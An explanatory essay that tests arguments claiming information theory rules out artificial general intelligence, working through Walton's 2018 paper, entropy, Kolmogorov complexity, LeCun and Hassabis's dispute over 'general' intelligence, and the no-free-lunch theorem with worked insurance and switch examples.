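# Do information-theoretic limits rule out artificial general intelligence? How to judge the arguments

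## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, although writers disagree about how much "general" should cover. Some writers approach the question of whether AGI can exist through the nature of information. They reason that AI processes information, all information processing has limits, and so AGI will have limits too. Walton (2018) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limitations of Information*. Walton takes the general information-processing view, which treats people, organisations, animals and computers as processors of information, and derives limits for all of them.

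A limit claim is a statement that some fact about information makes a stated ability impossible or resource-intensive for a stated kind of system. The sentence "AGI will have limits" includes a kind of system but no ability, so almost anyone can accept it, since pocket calculators and mathematics professors have limits too. The dispute begins only when someone specifies which ability is limited and how severely.

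### Impossible, costly or fallible

People who say that information theory limits AGI may mean that AGI is impossible and no system of the stated kind could ever do the full range of tasks that humans can. They may mean that it is impractical because it would take more data, computing power or time than anyone can supply. Or they may mean only that AGI could exist but would make mistakes.

These conclusions need very different support. To show that AGI is impossible, one has to name a task that people can do and prove that no machine can do it. If people cannot do the task either, the proof does not rule out AGI, because the definition requires only what people can do. To show that AGI would take too many resources, one has to state how much it would need and how much is available, and the conclusion can be true in one decade and false in the next. It is easiest to show that AGI would be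 fallible, since any system that acts on noisy or incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong. This is also the weakest conclusion, because people are intelligent even though they make mistakes.

Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse one conclusion with another. "An AI cannot predict next year's sales" might mean that no method of prediction exists, that the necessary data would cost more than the forecast is worth, or that the forecast will be off by some margin. Walton's own wording is fairly modest. Walton writes that "perfection is impossible", which is a claim about fallibility, and that AGI research faces "difficult information theoretic problems to be overcome", which is a claim about difficulty. Neither means that AGI cannot exist.

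### Three measures of information

Entropy is Shannon's measure, in bits, of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948, wanted to know how efficiently a channel could carry messages, and in his measure a rare outcome counts for more than a common one because it is more surprising. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Entropy is the average of this over all the possible outcomes:

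H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Each side of a fair coin has probability ½ and carries 1 bit, so the entropy of a toss is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, heads carries only 0.152 bits and tails carries 3.322, so the entropy is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. A toss of this coin has less than half the uncertainty of a fair toss, and a toss of a coin with two heads has no uncertainty.

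*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains the practical meaning of entropy through Shannon's coding theorem. If the probabilities of a source are known, the best code for its outcomes needs between H and H + 1 bits on average. The entropies of independent tosses add up, so 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, treated as one outcome, have an entropy of 469 bits. A good code can therefore store the record in between 469 and 470 bits on average, compared with 1,000 for a plain list of heads and tails. These figures depend on the probabilities, so anyone who bases a limit claim on entropy needs to explain what the probabilities are and where they came from.

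Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a faulty sensor reports the result wrongly one time in ten. Before the report, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the observer is 90% sure of the result, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the report has supplied 0.531 bits. A sensor that is wrong half the time would supply no information. One that is always wrong would supply the full bit, because the observer could reverse its readings.

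Mutual information is an average, and Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a single observation can leave an observer less certain than before. For example, suppose an alarm is silent on 98 days out of 100. There is never a fault when it is silent, and there is an even chance of one when it rings. Before anyone checks the alarm, the chance of a fault is 1 in 100 and the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. If the alarm is ringing, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. On average, the alarm still removes about 0.06 of the 0.08 bits.

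The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing data cannot increase the mutual information between the data and their source. No analysis of the faulty sensor's report can therefore yield more than 0.531 bits about the toss.

Entropy describes a source, while Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a single object contains. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, "print 0 a million times". Most of that program is fixed overhead, and the number takes about 20 bits to write down, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about a million bits.

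In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show why by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. With k = 20, fewer than one in a million possible records of coin flips can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first million binary digits of π show no obvious pattern, yet a short program prints them. The choice of programming language matters little, because adding a translator converts a program in one language into a program in another, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the string.

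For long runs from a simple source, the two approaches agree closely. A million tosses of the 90/10 coin compress to about 469,000 bits, the number of tosses times the entropy of each. But if a source sends one of two books, each with probability ½, its entropy is 1 bit, even if each book takes millions of bits to describe on its own. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov similarly said that Shannon's measure suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that he could not see how to apply it to a novel. An argument that begins with the entropy of a source and ends with the complexity of one text has switched from one quantity to another.

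Kolmogorov complexity also provides an example of a real impossibility, since no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A program can find shorter and shorter descriptions of a string, but in general it can't tell whether the latest one is the shortest. This does little harm in practice. Ordinary compression software such as gzip gives an upper bound on the complexity, and Grünwald and Vitányi note that for many compressors the bound is close to the true value on most of the strings people care about. So a theorem can rule out a perfect, fully general solution to a task without ruling out useful approximate ones.

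### Information processing and computation

Many writers use "information processing" and "computation" interchangeably. Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Information processing, computation, and cognition*, call this the foremost of several myths about the two ideas in cognitive science. Their companion paper, *Computation vs. Information Processing*, traces the confusion to the history of the field. The idea of computation came from mathematical logic in the 1930s, when Alan Turing and others defined precisely what it means to follow a step-by-step procedure. The idea of information came from control and communication engineering in the 1940s. The cyberneticians, who studied control in animals and machines, combined the two by describing the brain as a computer that takes in information and uses it to guide the body. At first they were fairly clear that the two ideas played different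 roles, but many of the psychologists and AI researchers who came after them stopped paying attention to the difference.

Digital computation, in the strict sense that Turing's theorems concern, means processing strings of digits according to a rule. A digit here is any state that the machine can reliably distinguish from other states. It need not represent a number or anything else.

Information, by contrast, has to do with the reduction of uncertainty, and Piccinini and Scarantino distinguish three senses of the word. The spoken sentence "I have a toothache" can carry information in all three. It carries Shannon information if we can model it well as the output of a random process that could have produced other letters. It carries natural information if people reliably say it when they have a toothache, just as smoke is a sign of fire. It carries non-natural information because English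 words have conventional meanings, which the sentence keeps even when the speaker is lying. Shannon's measure covers only the first sense. By that measure, gibberish can carry more information than the word "avocado" if the gibberish was less expected.

Computation can happen without information processing. A computer can alphabetize a list of meaningless words by the same steps it would use for meaningful ones. Most steps in a computation are also deterministic, so each new digit they produce has probability 1 and adds no Shannon information. Information processing can also happen without computation, because a continuous signal can carry information and an analogue device can process it without digits.

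Piccinini and Scarantino use "generic computation" for any process that manipulates signals by a rule and depends only on differences within the signals, whatever material they are made of. By this definition, information processing is always generic computation. They call the resulting claim that thinking involves generic computation trivial, and they leave open whether thinking is digital computation.

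*Intelligence as Information Processing*, an essay on brains, swarms and computers, also defines computation broadly, as the transformation of information. This definition is fine, but a writer who uses it to establish that brains, companies and AI systems all "compute" needs a separate argument before applying to all of them a theorem that Turing proved about computation in the strict sense.

### What each approach can establish

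Computability theory is about what algorithms can do at all. *Computation and information*, a later chapter by Piccinini and Scarantino, explains that an ordinary computer can run any program until it runs out of time or memory, but that most functions that turn one string of digits into another can't be computed by any program. The best-known example is the halting function, whose value indicates whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Complexity theory is about how much time and memory an algorithm needs. Quantum computers show the difference between the two theories, because they can compute exactly the same functions as ordinary computers but can compute some of them more efficiently.

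Information theory describes how much a person or machine can learn from the available evidence. With the faulty sensor, the best policy is to believe its report, which is wrong one time in ten. A supercomputer would be wrong as often as a person, because extra computing power does not lower the error rate. Extra evidence can lower it. With three such sensors whose errors are independent, an observer who goes with the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time.

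Chess is the opposite case. The rules determine how a game between perfect players would end, so no evidence is missing, and the only difficulty is the enormous search needed to find the answer. A faster computer or a better algorithm would help with that search, but another sensor would not.

The choice of theory therefore largely determines which conclusion an argument can reach. Computability theory can show that no program can do a task, and complexity theory can show that a task takes a lot of time or memory. Information theory can show that every processor working from a fixed body of evidence must make at least a certain number of errors. To conclude from this that AGI is impossible, one would also have to show that an AI system could never obtain the missing evidence, and that people either have it or manage without it. An argument based only on the premise that "AI processes information"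 shows neither.

This report starts with Walton's argument because it is the fullest case to test. The first checks cover what "general" means and where a system's information comes from. The next cover what reasoning, learning and control, and causal inference require, and then the limits on any physical system that predicts the world it belongs to. The last two cover whether the same limits apply to people and ordinary computers, and how the predicted limits compare with what AI systems do.

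## Walton's argument from information processing in general

Walton wrote the 2018 paper while working at Capgemini, a technology consultancy. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *Information* on the Singularity, the idea that computers will become smarter than the people who created them. The guest editors, Logan and Braga, invited articles on both sides, although their own lead article, *The Emperor of Strong AI Has no Clothes*, was critical of the idea. Most of Walton's paper is advice for organisations that want to use machine learning, and only one section is about AGI. Much of its vocabulary comes from business technology, and some from Darwin.

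To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a homeowner claims £2,000 from an insurer for a carpet ruined by a leaking pipe. The policy started on 1 March. The claim is valid if the leak began after that, but fraudulent if it began earlier, because the homeowner then bought the policy to pay for damage that was already under way. A plumber inspects the pipe and estimates that the leak began one day after the policy started. Walton mentions insurance claims only briefly, as an example of a business process, so the details here are illustrative.

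### Entities, ecosystems and fitness

In Walton's terms, an interacting entity is anything that uses information to deal with its surroundings. The homeowner, the plumber, the insurer and the insurer's software are all examples. Entities gain resources such as money, food or votes through their interactions. Those that do well tend to last, or to leave successors such as children or new versions of a product. Walton uses "selection pressures" to mean whatever determines which entities do well, including markets, elections and natural selection.

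Entities under similar pressures form information ecosystems, each with its own conventions about which symbols to use, what they mean and what counts as good evidence. Mathematicians form one ecosystem and banking systems another. Some ecosystems are closer than others. Walton (2015), in *Digital Information and Value*, notes that English-speaking physicists and chemists have more in common than people and internet routers do. Problems often arise when information passes from one ecosystem to another. For example, the homeowner may write "flood" on the form when the insurer uses the word only for water from outside.

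Conventions about evidence differ too. *A Model for Information* (Walton, 2014) compares scientists, who rely on careful experiments and peer review, with people in conversation, who ask each other questions. The scientists get more reliable information but use far more resources. Both sets of conventions only have to be good enough for the circumstances that shaped them, and Walton warns against relying on them elsewhere. For example, a claims process that grew up around paper receipts may work badly once anyone can make a convincing fake in seconds.

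Walton judges information by its pace, friction and quality, which *Information Evolution and Organisations* (Walton, 2019) defines most plainly. Pace is how fast an entity produces the information, friction is how many resources it uses, and quality is how well the result meets the needs of the situation. For the leak, pace is the number of days the insurer takes to decide, friction is the cost of staff and inspections, and quality is how well the evidence helps it reach the right decision.

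Fitness is how well an entity achieves good outcomes, and it has three levels:

| Level | Meaning | For the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fitness | Doing well in a single interaction | Deciding this claim correctly |
| Broad fitness | Doing well across many interactions, perhaps of different kinds | Handling all claims and complaints within budget, and treating customers fairly |
| Adaptiveness | Doing well when the kinds of interaction change | Coping when fraudsters start sending AI-generated photographs |

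An entity can be strong at one level and weak at another. Software that has learned from past decisions may match them closely, which is narrow fitness, while repeating the prejudices of the people who made them. The problem may show up only after thousands of claims.

Pace and friction are easy to express as numbers, but quality usually isn't. Walton (2015), in *Measures of Information*, compares the accuracy of two interpretations by whether the set of things covered by one contains the set covered by the other. Suppose that "storm damage", by the insurer's convention, covers roofs, fences and chimneys. A claims handler who applies the term to roofs and fences is more accurate than one who applies it only to roofs. But if one handler counts only fences and another only chimneys, neither set contains the other, and the method can't rank them. Walton (2017), in *Information and Inference*,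 concludes that the overall quality of an inference can't in general be expressed as a number, and that only some pairs of inferences are comparable.

This is very different from Shannon's theory. The 2018 argument does not use entropy or mutual information, and Walton calls the problems facing AGI "information theoretic" in the sense of, roughly, "to do with how entities use information". It is fine to define information in another way. In the encyclopedia entry *Information*, Bates (2018) sorts the concept's many definitions into seven categories and argues that it would be disingenuous to present a single unified one. But a theorem about one kind of information does not carry over to another. The data processing inequality is about mutual information, so it does not support a claim about quality in Walton's sense.

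### The combinatorial problem

An entity has to settle on a single action in response to the state of its surroundings, even if the action is to do nothing. There are far more possible states, outcomes and links between them than any entity can process. Walton calls this the combinatorial problem, and the cybernetician Ross Ashby raised a similar one in the 1950s.

If the insurer's claim form has 30 yes-or-no questions, there are 2³⁰ ways to fill it in, or just over a billion. An insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year would need more than 10,000 years to see each version once, and ten more questions would multiply that time by 1,024. The insurer therefore can't work from a list that gives the right decision for every possible form. Walton accepted in 2018 that faster processors and larger datasets had helped, but judged that they were still a long way from solving the problem.

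However, a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a task hard. If the right decision depends on only three of the 30 answers, the insurer has eight cases to learn. Walton recognises that the world has such patterns, and quotes Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two researchers on human reasoning, who write that "dependable regularities" are what make inference possible. The combinatorial problem rules out checking every possibility, but how much it hinders an entity that uses regularities well depends on how regular its surroundings are, which Walton does not estimate.

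### Symbols and borderline cases

Symbols partly solve this problem. Walton calls any connected region of space and time a "slice", which could be a pipe at one moment or a leak over two weeks. A full description of a slice would be enormous, but a symbol can stand for it without including every detail. A symbol can also stand for a set of slices that have something in common. The word "leak" covers millions of events, and a claims handler who reads it knows which rules apply without seeing the leak.

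This solves only part of the problem, because a thing is either in a set or out of it. The insurer has to treat the claim as valid or fraudulent, even though the date of the leak can fall anywhere on a continuous scale. When a case is close to the boundary, a small error can put it on the wrong side, so the insurer needs very good information. Walton calls this the discrimination problem. It is most extreme in chaotic systems, where arbitrarily small differences can lead to very different outcomes.

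Suppose the plumber's estimates have a typical error (a standard deviation) of three days, and that before the inspection the leak was equally likely to have begun on any date. If the plumber dates a leak to 20 days after the policy started, the chance that it began before the policy is less than one in a billion. For this leak, which the plumber dates to one day after the policy started, the chance is 37 percent.

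More inspections would help, but slowly, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent inspections. To bring the chance of fraud down to 5 percent, the insurer would need 25 inspections if their average were still one day after the start, or about 100 if it were half a day after.

Whether the insurer should buy another 24 inspections depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that paying a fraudulent claim loses the £2,000, and that refusing an honest customer costs £3,000 in complaints and lost business. Paying has an expected loss of 0.37 × £2,000 = £740, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.63 × £3,000 = £1,890. At £150 each, the inspections would cost £3,600, but even perfect knowledge would save only £740 on average. The insurer therefore does better to pay the claim now than to buy all 24, although it will be wrong in more than a third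 of such cases.

Walton likewise treats the discrimination problem in machine learning as a question of how many false positives and false negatives one can tolerate. *The Limitations of Decision-Making* (Walton, 2020) restates it as the principle that information must be good enough to distinguish more favourable outcomes from less favourable ones. Some mistakes are therefore unavoidable without unreasonable expense, but an insurer can still handle claims well if most of them lie far from the decision boundary.

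### Shortcuts and their side effects

Thorough processing takes a lot of time and resources, so entities take shortcuts. One shortcut, which Walton calls output collapse, is to reduce a range of possibilities to a single answer. An entity must do this at some point, as the insurer must finally pay or refuse. It does the most harm when it happens at several stages along the way.

Suppose the insurer also checks the homeowner's photographs and receipt. There is a 63 percent chance that the leak began after the policy started, a 70 percent chance that the photographs are genuine and an 80 percent chance that the receipt is genuine. If each check passes on only its most likely answer, the final stage receives three answers of "yes" and pays. But if the three are independent, the chance that all three answers are correct is 0.63 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 35 percent. The expected loss is now about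 £1,290 for paying and £1,060 for refusing, so the insurer should refuse. If each check had passed on its probability instead, the insurer would have made the better decision with the same evidence.

Another shortcut, which Walton calls quality by proxy, is to judge information by its source. The insurer may accept any report from an approved plumber without checking the work, which is reliable as long as the plumber deserves the reputation. Walton (2016), in *Information and Meaning*, explains that entities rely on authority, brand or reputation because assessing quality directly is too difficult in practice.

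These shortcuts tend to accumulate. In *Information Evolution and Organisations*, Walton argues that unless something protects quality, entities will increase pace and reduce friction at its expense, because those benefits arrive sooner. An insurer that cancels half its inspections saves money this month, but may take a year to notice that it has been paying more fraudulent claims.

As a remedy, Walton recommends challenge, which means giving someone the job of finding mistakes. Defence lawyers do this in criminal trials, experimenters in science, and testers in software companies. An insurer could have a separate team investigate a sample of settled claims. Walton adds that the team can do this properly only if the software's reasoning is open enough to examine, and that the team should look for unfairness and outdated rules as well as individual errors.

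### Three kinds of inference

Walton distinguishes inference from content, from causation and from similarity, and works out the details in *Information and Inference*.

Content inference applies rules to symbols without checking what the symbols stand for. If the policy excludes leaks that began before 1 March and the plumber's report has the wrong date, a program that compares the two dates will follow the rules but reach the wrong conclusion. Walton also gives an example from arithmetic. Two apples and two apples make four apples, but two piles and two piles may make one big pile. The addition rule is the same in both cases, and only someone who knows how piles behave can see that it may not apply to them.

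Causal inference relies on a physical process that connects one time to another. For example, one can predict from rain now that wheat will be taller later. One can also reason backwards, as the plumber does when working out when the leak began from the depth of the rot in the floorboards and the speed at which wood rots.

Similarity inference extends a pattern from known cases to new ones. If 15 of 100 past claims made in the first week of a policy were fraudulent, the insurer can expect about 15 of the next 100 such claims to be fraudulent, without knowing anything about pipes.

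Walton's premise is that machine learning rests on similarity. If so, its conclusions are only as good as the regularities in its data, which may not be enough to settle borderline cases. The insurer's statistics show that early claims are risky, but they can't show whether this leak began before or after 1 March. The rot in the floorboards might show that. Walton therefore suggests that some hard cases may require causal inference, and says that complex simulations are not "amenable to machine learning" in the foreseeable future because they depend on complex theoretical models.

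This is the most specific claim about AI in the paper, but the paper gives little argument for it. The speed at which wood rots is itself a regularity. A learning system given enough records of leaks with known dates might learn it from the similarities between them and use it to date new leaks. Walton does not explain what would prevent this. Whether a learner can gain causal knowledge depends partly on its data, for instance on whether they include experimental results.

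### Tight integration against adaptiveness

Walton calls the separate parts of an entity its components. The insurer's components might include programs that check photographs, check receipts and make payments. Tight connections between them help both narrow and broad fitness, because a claim can pass through quickly and cheaply, but loose connections help adaptiveness, because engineers can change one component without disturbing the others.

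Suppose the payment program pays automatically whenever the photograph checker gives a score above 70. Engineers retrain the checker to catch a new kind of fake, and genuine photographs that used to score 80 now score 65. The checker is better at catching fakes, but the insurer has stopped paying honest customers automatically. This is easy to fix once someone notices it, but much harder when dozens of components learn from different data at different times, because each round of learning can create new dependencies between them.

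Changing the overall arrangement of components is harder still. Walton describes it as a change of kind rather than degree, so does not expect steady progress towards more adaptable systems. The evidence is the technology industry's experience of redesigning business systems, which supports the view that such changes are expensive but does not show any limit on what a redesigned system could do.

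### The questions for AGI

Walton applies this analysis to AGI by asking how to determine an AGI's fitness, how to integrate its parts and how it will handle abstractions.

The fitness of a narrow system is fairly easy to determine. An insurer can test its claims software on old claims whose outcomes it knows, and developers can judge a chess program by whether it wins. AGI would have many kinds of interaction, in many combinations, so no one could list all the tests it should pass. Its broad fitness would also include obeying laws, respecting moral and cultural expectations and resisting attacks. Developers could use another AI system to generate the tests, but people would still have to define a good result for that system. Developers could also let AGI learn from its mistakes in the real world, but Walton thinks people would find this hard to accept for risky activities.

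This gives good reason to doubt that anyone could fully check an AGI before using it. It does not show that AGI is impossible to build, because a system can have an ability that nobody knows how to test completely.

The question about integration arises because Walton thought AGI would probably have to combine many learning components, each with the conventions of a different ecosystem. Walton predicted this because developers in 2018 were applying machine learning separately to each task. Conventions from one area can cause errors in another, which Walton calls tangling. If the homeowner writes that the leak began "about a week ago" and a program treats this as exactly seven days, it has applied the conventions of arithmetic to ordinary speech, and an honest claim may look fraudulent.

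Walton doubts that a system could learn to avoid all such errors, because there may be too many combinations of conventions to identify, let alone find data for. The difficulty would be worst for an AGI made of separately trained parts. Nothing about information requires an AGI to be built that way, and developers have since built single models that do many kinds of work.

Abstractions raise a different concern. In deep learning, the early layers of a network detect simple properties, and the later layers work with what the early ones have detected. Walton regards the later layers as doing content processing, since they handle abstractions without going back to the events behind them. This does little harm in a narrow system, but in an AGI with many components, a poor abstraction in one place could affect conclusions elsewhere, much as a wrong date on the plumber's report affects every later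 step in the claim.

To avoid this, an AGI would have to check its abstractions against events whenever necessary, and Walton thinks this would take more computing power than anyone can expect to have in the foreseeable future. AGI will therefore probably rely on abstractions and lose some quality. But Walton admits that without a definite model of AGI, "the impact of this is unclear". The loss could mean an occasional mistake or a complete failure, and the argument provides no way to tell which.

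Walton concludes that AGI research will need good answers to these questions, but does not say that good answers are impossible. The paper contains no theorem or experiment. Walton says that current experience of AI validates the analysis, and cites cases in which machine learning systems produced biased or unacceptable results. Those cases are evidence that the difficulties were real in 2018, but they can't show whether more capable systems would still have them.

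### The published peer review

The journal published the reviewers' comments along with Walton's replies. One reviewer found the conclusion obvious. In the version the reviewer read, Walton ended by warning that reaching AGI would take more than a "linear extrapolation" of existing technology, and that researchers still faced major difficulties. The reviewer thought this point didn't need so many definitions, and asked for at least one empirical example.

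Walton replied that the paper was about using AI in organisations as well as research, and that it already included some examples on subjects such as business rules and ethics. Walton also argued that AGI research will have to deal with these difficulties because even narrow AI runs into them. To make the connection with the rest of the paper clearer, Walton changed the final sentence to refer to difficult information-theoretic problems.

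The reviewer was right that one can accept the conclusion without the theory. The empirical example the reviewer requested would have shown whether the theory adds anything, for instance by testing whether errors become more common after a company retrains its components at different times. The new wording did not provide one. It also removed the remark about linear extrapolation, which later events could have proved wrong, although a similar remark about linear progress remains in the body of the paper. Walton was right that the abstract terms refer to real problems, since companies do have to deal with borderline cases, biased data and software that stops working properly when one part changes.

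Another reviewer praised the writing but disagreed with the philosophical approach, and called the paper an extended opinion piece without research results. This reviewer thought some of its points were so general that they might apply to all of computer science, although the discussion of reasoning and causation showed that the subject was AI. Walton replied that the generality was deliberate, that the ideas apply well beyond computer science, and that many of them can only be seen from a general point of view. A third reviewer recommended publishing the paper as it was.

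Walton was right to defend generality, which is not a fault in itself. The law of conservation of energy applies to every machine, and it still rules out perpetual motion machines. Walton's limits, however, don't rule out any task. They describe trade-offs that apply to the insurer's human staff as much as to its software, and the staff still settle claims. The second reviewer was therefore right to look for something specific to AI, and the best candidate in the paper is the premise that machine learning rests on similarity.

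## Fixing what "general" means before testing a limit

The same limit can rule out AGI or have no bearing on it, depending on what "general" means. It can mean succeeding at every possible task, including tasks with no pattern. It can mean doing well across all the tasks that a computer program could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. Or it can mean handling roughly the range of tasks that people handle, which is the usual meaning in discussions of AGI.

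These meanings are very different. Suppose someone labels each of a million photographs "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. Every photograph has a correct label, so predicting the labels of unseen photographs is a possible task, but no amount of skill helps with it. A very short program could set the task of continuing the sequence 3, 6, 9, 12. People handle tasks such as filling in a tax return, which follows rules, unlike the coin tosses, though those rules would take a much longer program than the sequence.

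Definitions of AGI based on human ability also differ in scope. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts published definitions by scope and by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. One definition requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task that people can do. A system that could never learn brain surgery might meet the well-educated-adult standard, since most educated adults can't perform it either, but it would fail a standard that covers everything people can learn.

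Goldfeder and colleagues object that none of these definitions is really general, because human abilities are narrow. This is an objection to the name. A system that could do everything people can do would be just as capable whatever we called it.

### LeCun's count of possible functions

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote that paper, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, though people think of it as general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

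LeCun supports the claim with a count he had already outlined in a 2019 interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, each eye sends the brain one of 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. Recognising something, such as a cat, means answering "yes" to some patterns and "no" to the rest. A rule that answers for every pattern is a yes/no function, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) of them.

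In the December 2025 exchange, LeCun compared this with the capacity of the brain. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and each takes 32 bits to describe, a full description takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. So there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains of this kind, and together they can represent at most that many functions, which is an extremely small share of the total.

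Smaller numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Ten on/off inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A function assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. A learner with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states. If each state represents one function, the learner can represent at most one in every 2⁹²⁴ functions. To represent them all, it would need 1,024 bits, one for each pattern.

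By the same calculation, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits are enough to store any yes/no function of 51 inputs, but not of 52. Adding memory raises this limit slowly, because each extra input doubles the size of the table. A computer with 10²⁰ bits, about 30,000 times as many as LeCun's estimate for the brain, could store any such function of up to only 66 inputs.

The count is correct, and it rules out generality for people and for any machine of realistic size if "general" means able to succeed at every possible task. But it gives every function equal weight, and almost all of these functions are like the coin-toss labels. A function of ten yes-or-no inputs is a list of 1,024 answers, and as with the records of coin flips that Grünwald and Vitányi discuss, very few such lists have a description much shorter than the list itself. Recognising cats, reading and diagnosing a disease are among the few that do.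 The share of functions a brain can represent is therefore weak evidence about whether it covers the tasks people care about.

LeCun replies that people can't imagine the tasks they are missing. He compares these tasks to the motion of molecules in a gas. People can measure a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and they treat the remaining detail as heat. That detail might contain strong patterns that human brains can't notice. If so, some useful tasks lie outside the human range, but an AI system could be an AGI without doing them.

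LeCun makes a different point with a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random order. The same information would reach the brain, but LeCun expects the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because nearby points in a scene usually belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from nearby points would arrive far apart in the cortex.

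This is an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others. A convolutional network, a common design of artificial network for image recognition, also combines neighbouring points first, so it loses its advantage if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way. A network that connects every input to every neuron learns equally well from scrambled and normal images, but it usually needs more normal images than a convolutional network does. The brain's assumption about neighbours makes it more specialised and better at learning to see.

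### What Hassabis means by general

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he claims that a general system's design could in theory let it learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He describes brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

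This is compatible with LeCun's count, because Hassabis, unlike LeCun, does not fix the amount of memory. The 100-bit learner can represent very few of the functions of ten inputs. With 1,024 more bits of memory, it could learn any of them, provided that someone showed it all 1,024 answers. Every function in LeCun's count is computable, since a program can contain its whole table of answers.

However, Hassabis's argument depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory (and data)". To learn a patternless function of a million binary inputs, a system would need to see 2^1,000,000 answers, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Even then, it would only have recorded the answers. A system that can run any program also can't necessarily find the right one. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but this doesn't mean it can learn to diagnose a disease. Hassabis's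 argument shows that no computable task is in principle beyond what such a system could learn, but not how quickly a real brain or AI model would learn it.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar reply. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and argue that if it were, people could still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because their memory, time and attention are finite.

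LeCun and Hassabis both used chess as an example. LeCun said that people are bad at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Both observations are true. Computers' superiority at chess shows that human skill is well below the maximum, but people can still do many things that evolution never selected them for, such as inventing the game.

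Neither man was arguing that machines can't match people. In 2024, LeCun gave a lecture at Columbia University titled "How Could Machines Reach Human-level Intelligence", as Currin (2024) reports in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. LeCun does think that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and he called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. The count of functions doesn't support either of these claims, which are about a method and a date.

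### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis was referring to the no-free-lunch theorem when he conceded that finite systems must specialise. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Every learning method has the same expected accuracy on inputs it has not seen, when averaged over all possible functions with each counted equally. Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for search in 1997. All methods of searching for the best option perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, as long as they never check the same option twice.

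For example, suppose an electrician has connected a lamp to three switches, A, B and C, in an unknown way. The switches have eight possible settings. Someone tries five of them and finds that the lamp lights when only A is on and when all three are on. It stays dark when every switch is off, when only B is on and when only C is on. So far the lamp has been lit exactly when switch A was on.

Three settings remain: A with B, A with C, and B with C. Each might light the lamp or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 wirings fit everything seen so far. If all 256 possible wirings were equally likely at the start, these eight are equally likely now.

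An observer who predicts that the lamp will keep following A expects it to be on, on and off. This is right for all three settings in one of the eight wirings, for two settings in three wirings, for one setting in another three, and for none in the last. That makes 12 correct predictions out of 24, or 50 percent. An observer who predicts the opposite also gets 12, and so does someone who tosses a coin. The five results record what happens at those five settings, but they don't help predict the other three.

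The theorem therefore rules out a learner that does better than chance on average across all possible tasks, but only if all the wirings count equally. Suppose instead that electricians connect half of all lamps to a single switch, choosing A, B and C equally often, and wire the other half at random. Before the tests, the chance that the electrician deliberately connected this lamp to A alone is 1 in 6. Because a random wiring has a 1 in 32 chance of producing the same five results, the tests raise the chance of a deliberate connection to A alone to about 91 percent. An observer who predicts that the lamp will follow A can then expect to be right about 96 percent of the time.

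The observer's predictions improve only because of an assumption about electricians that happens to be true. In a building where electricians liked to mislead people, the same assumption would make the predictions worse than chance.

### Why real problems are different

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that AGI is infeasible if it has to cover everything computable. This would follow if success meant doing better than chance when every possible function counts equally. But if simple tasks count for more, the theorem no longer applies and some learners are better than others, so the conclusion does not follow.

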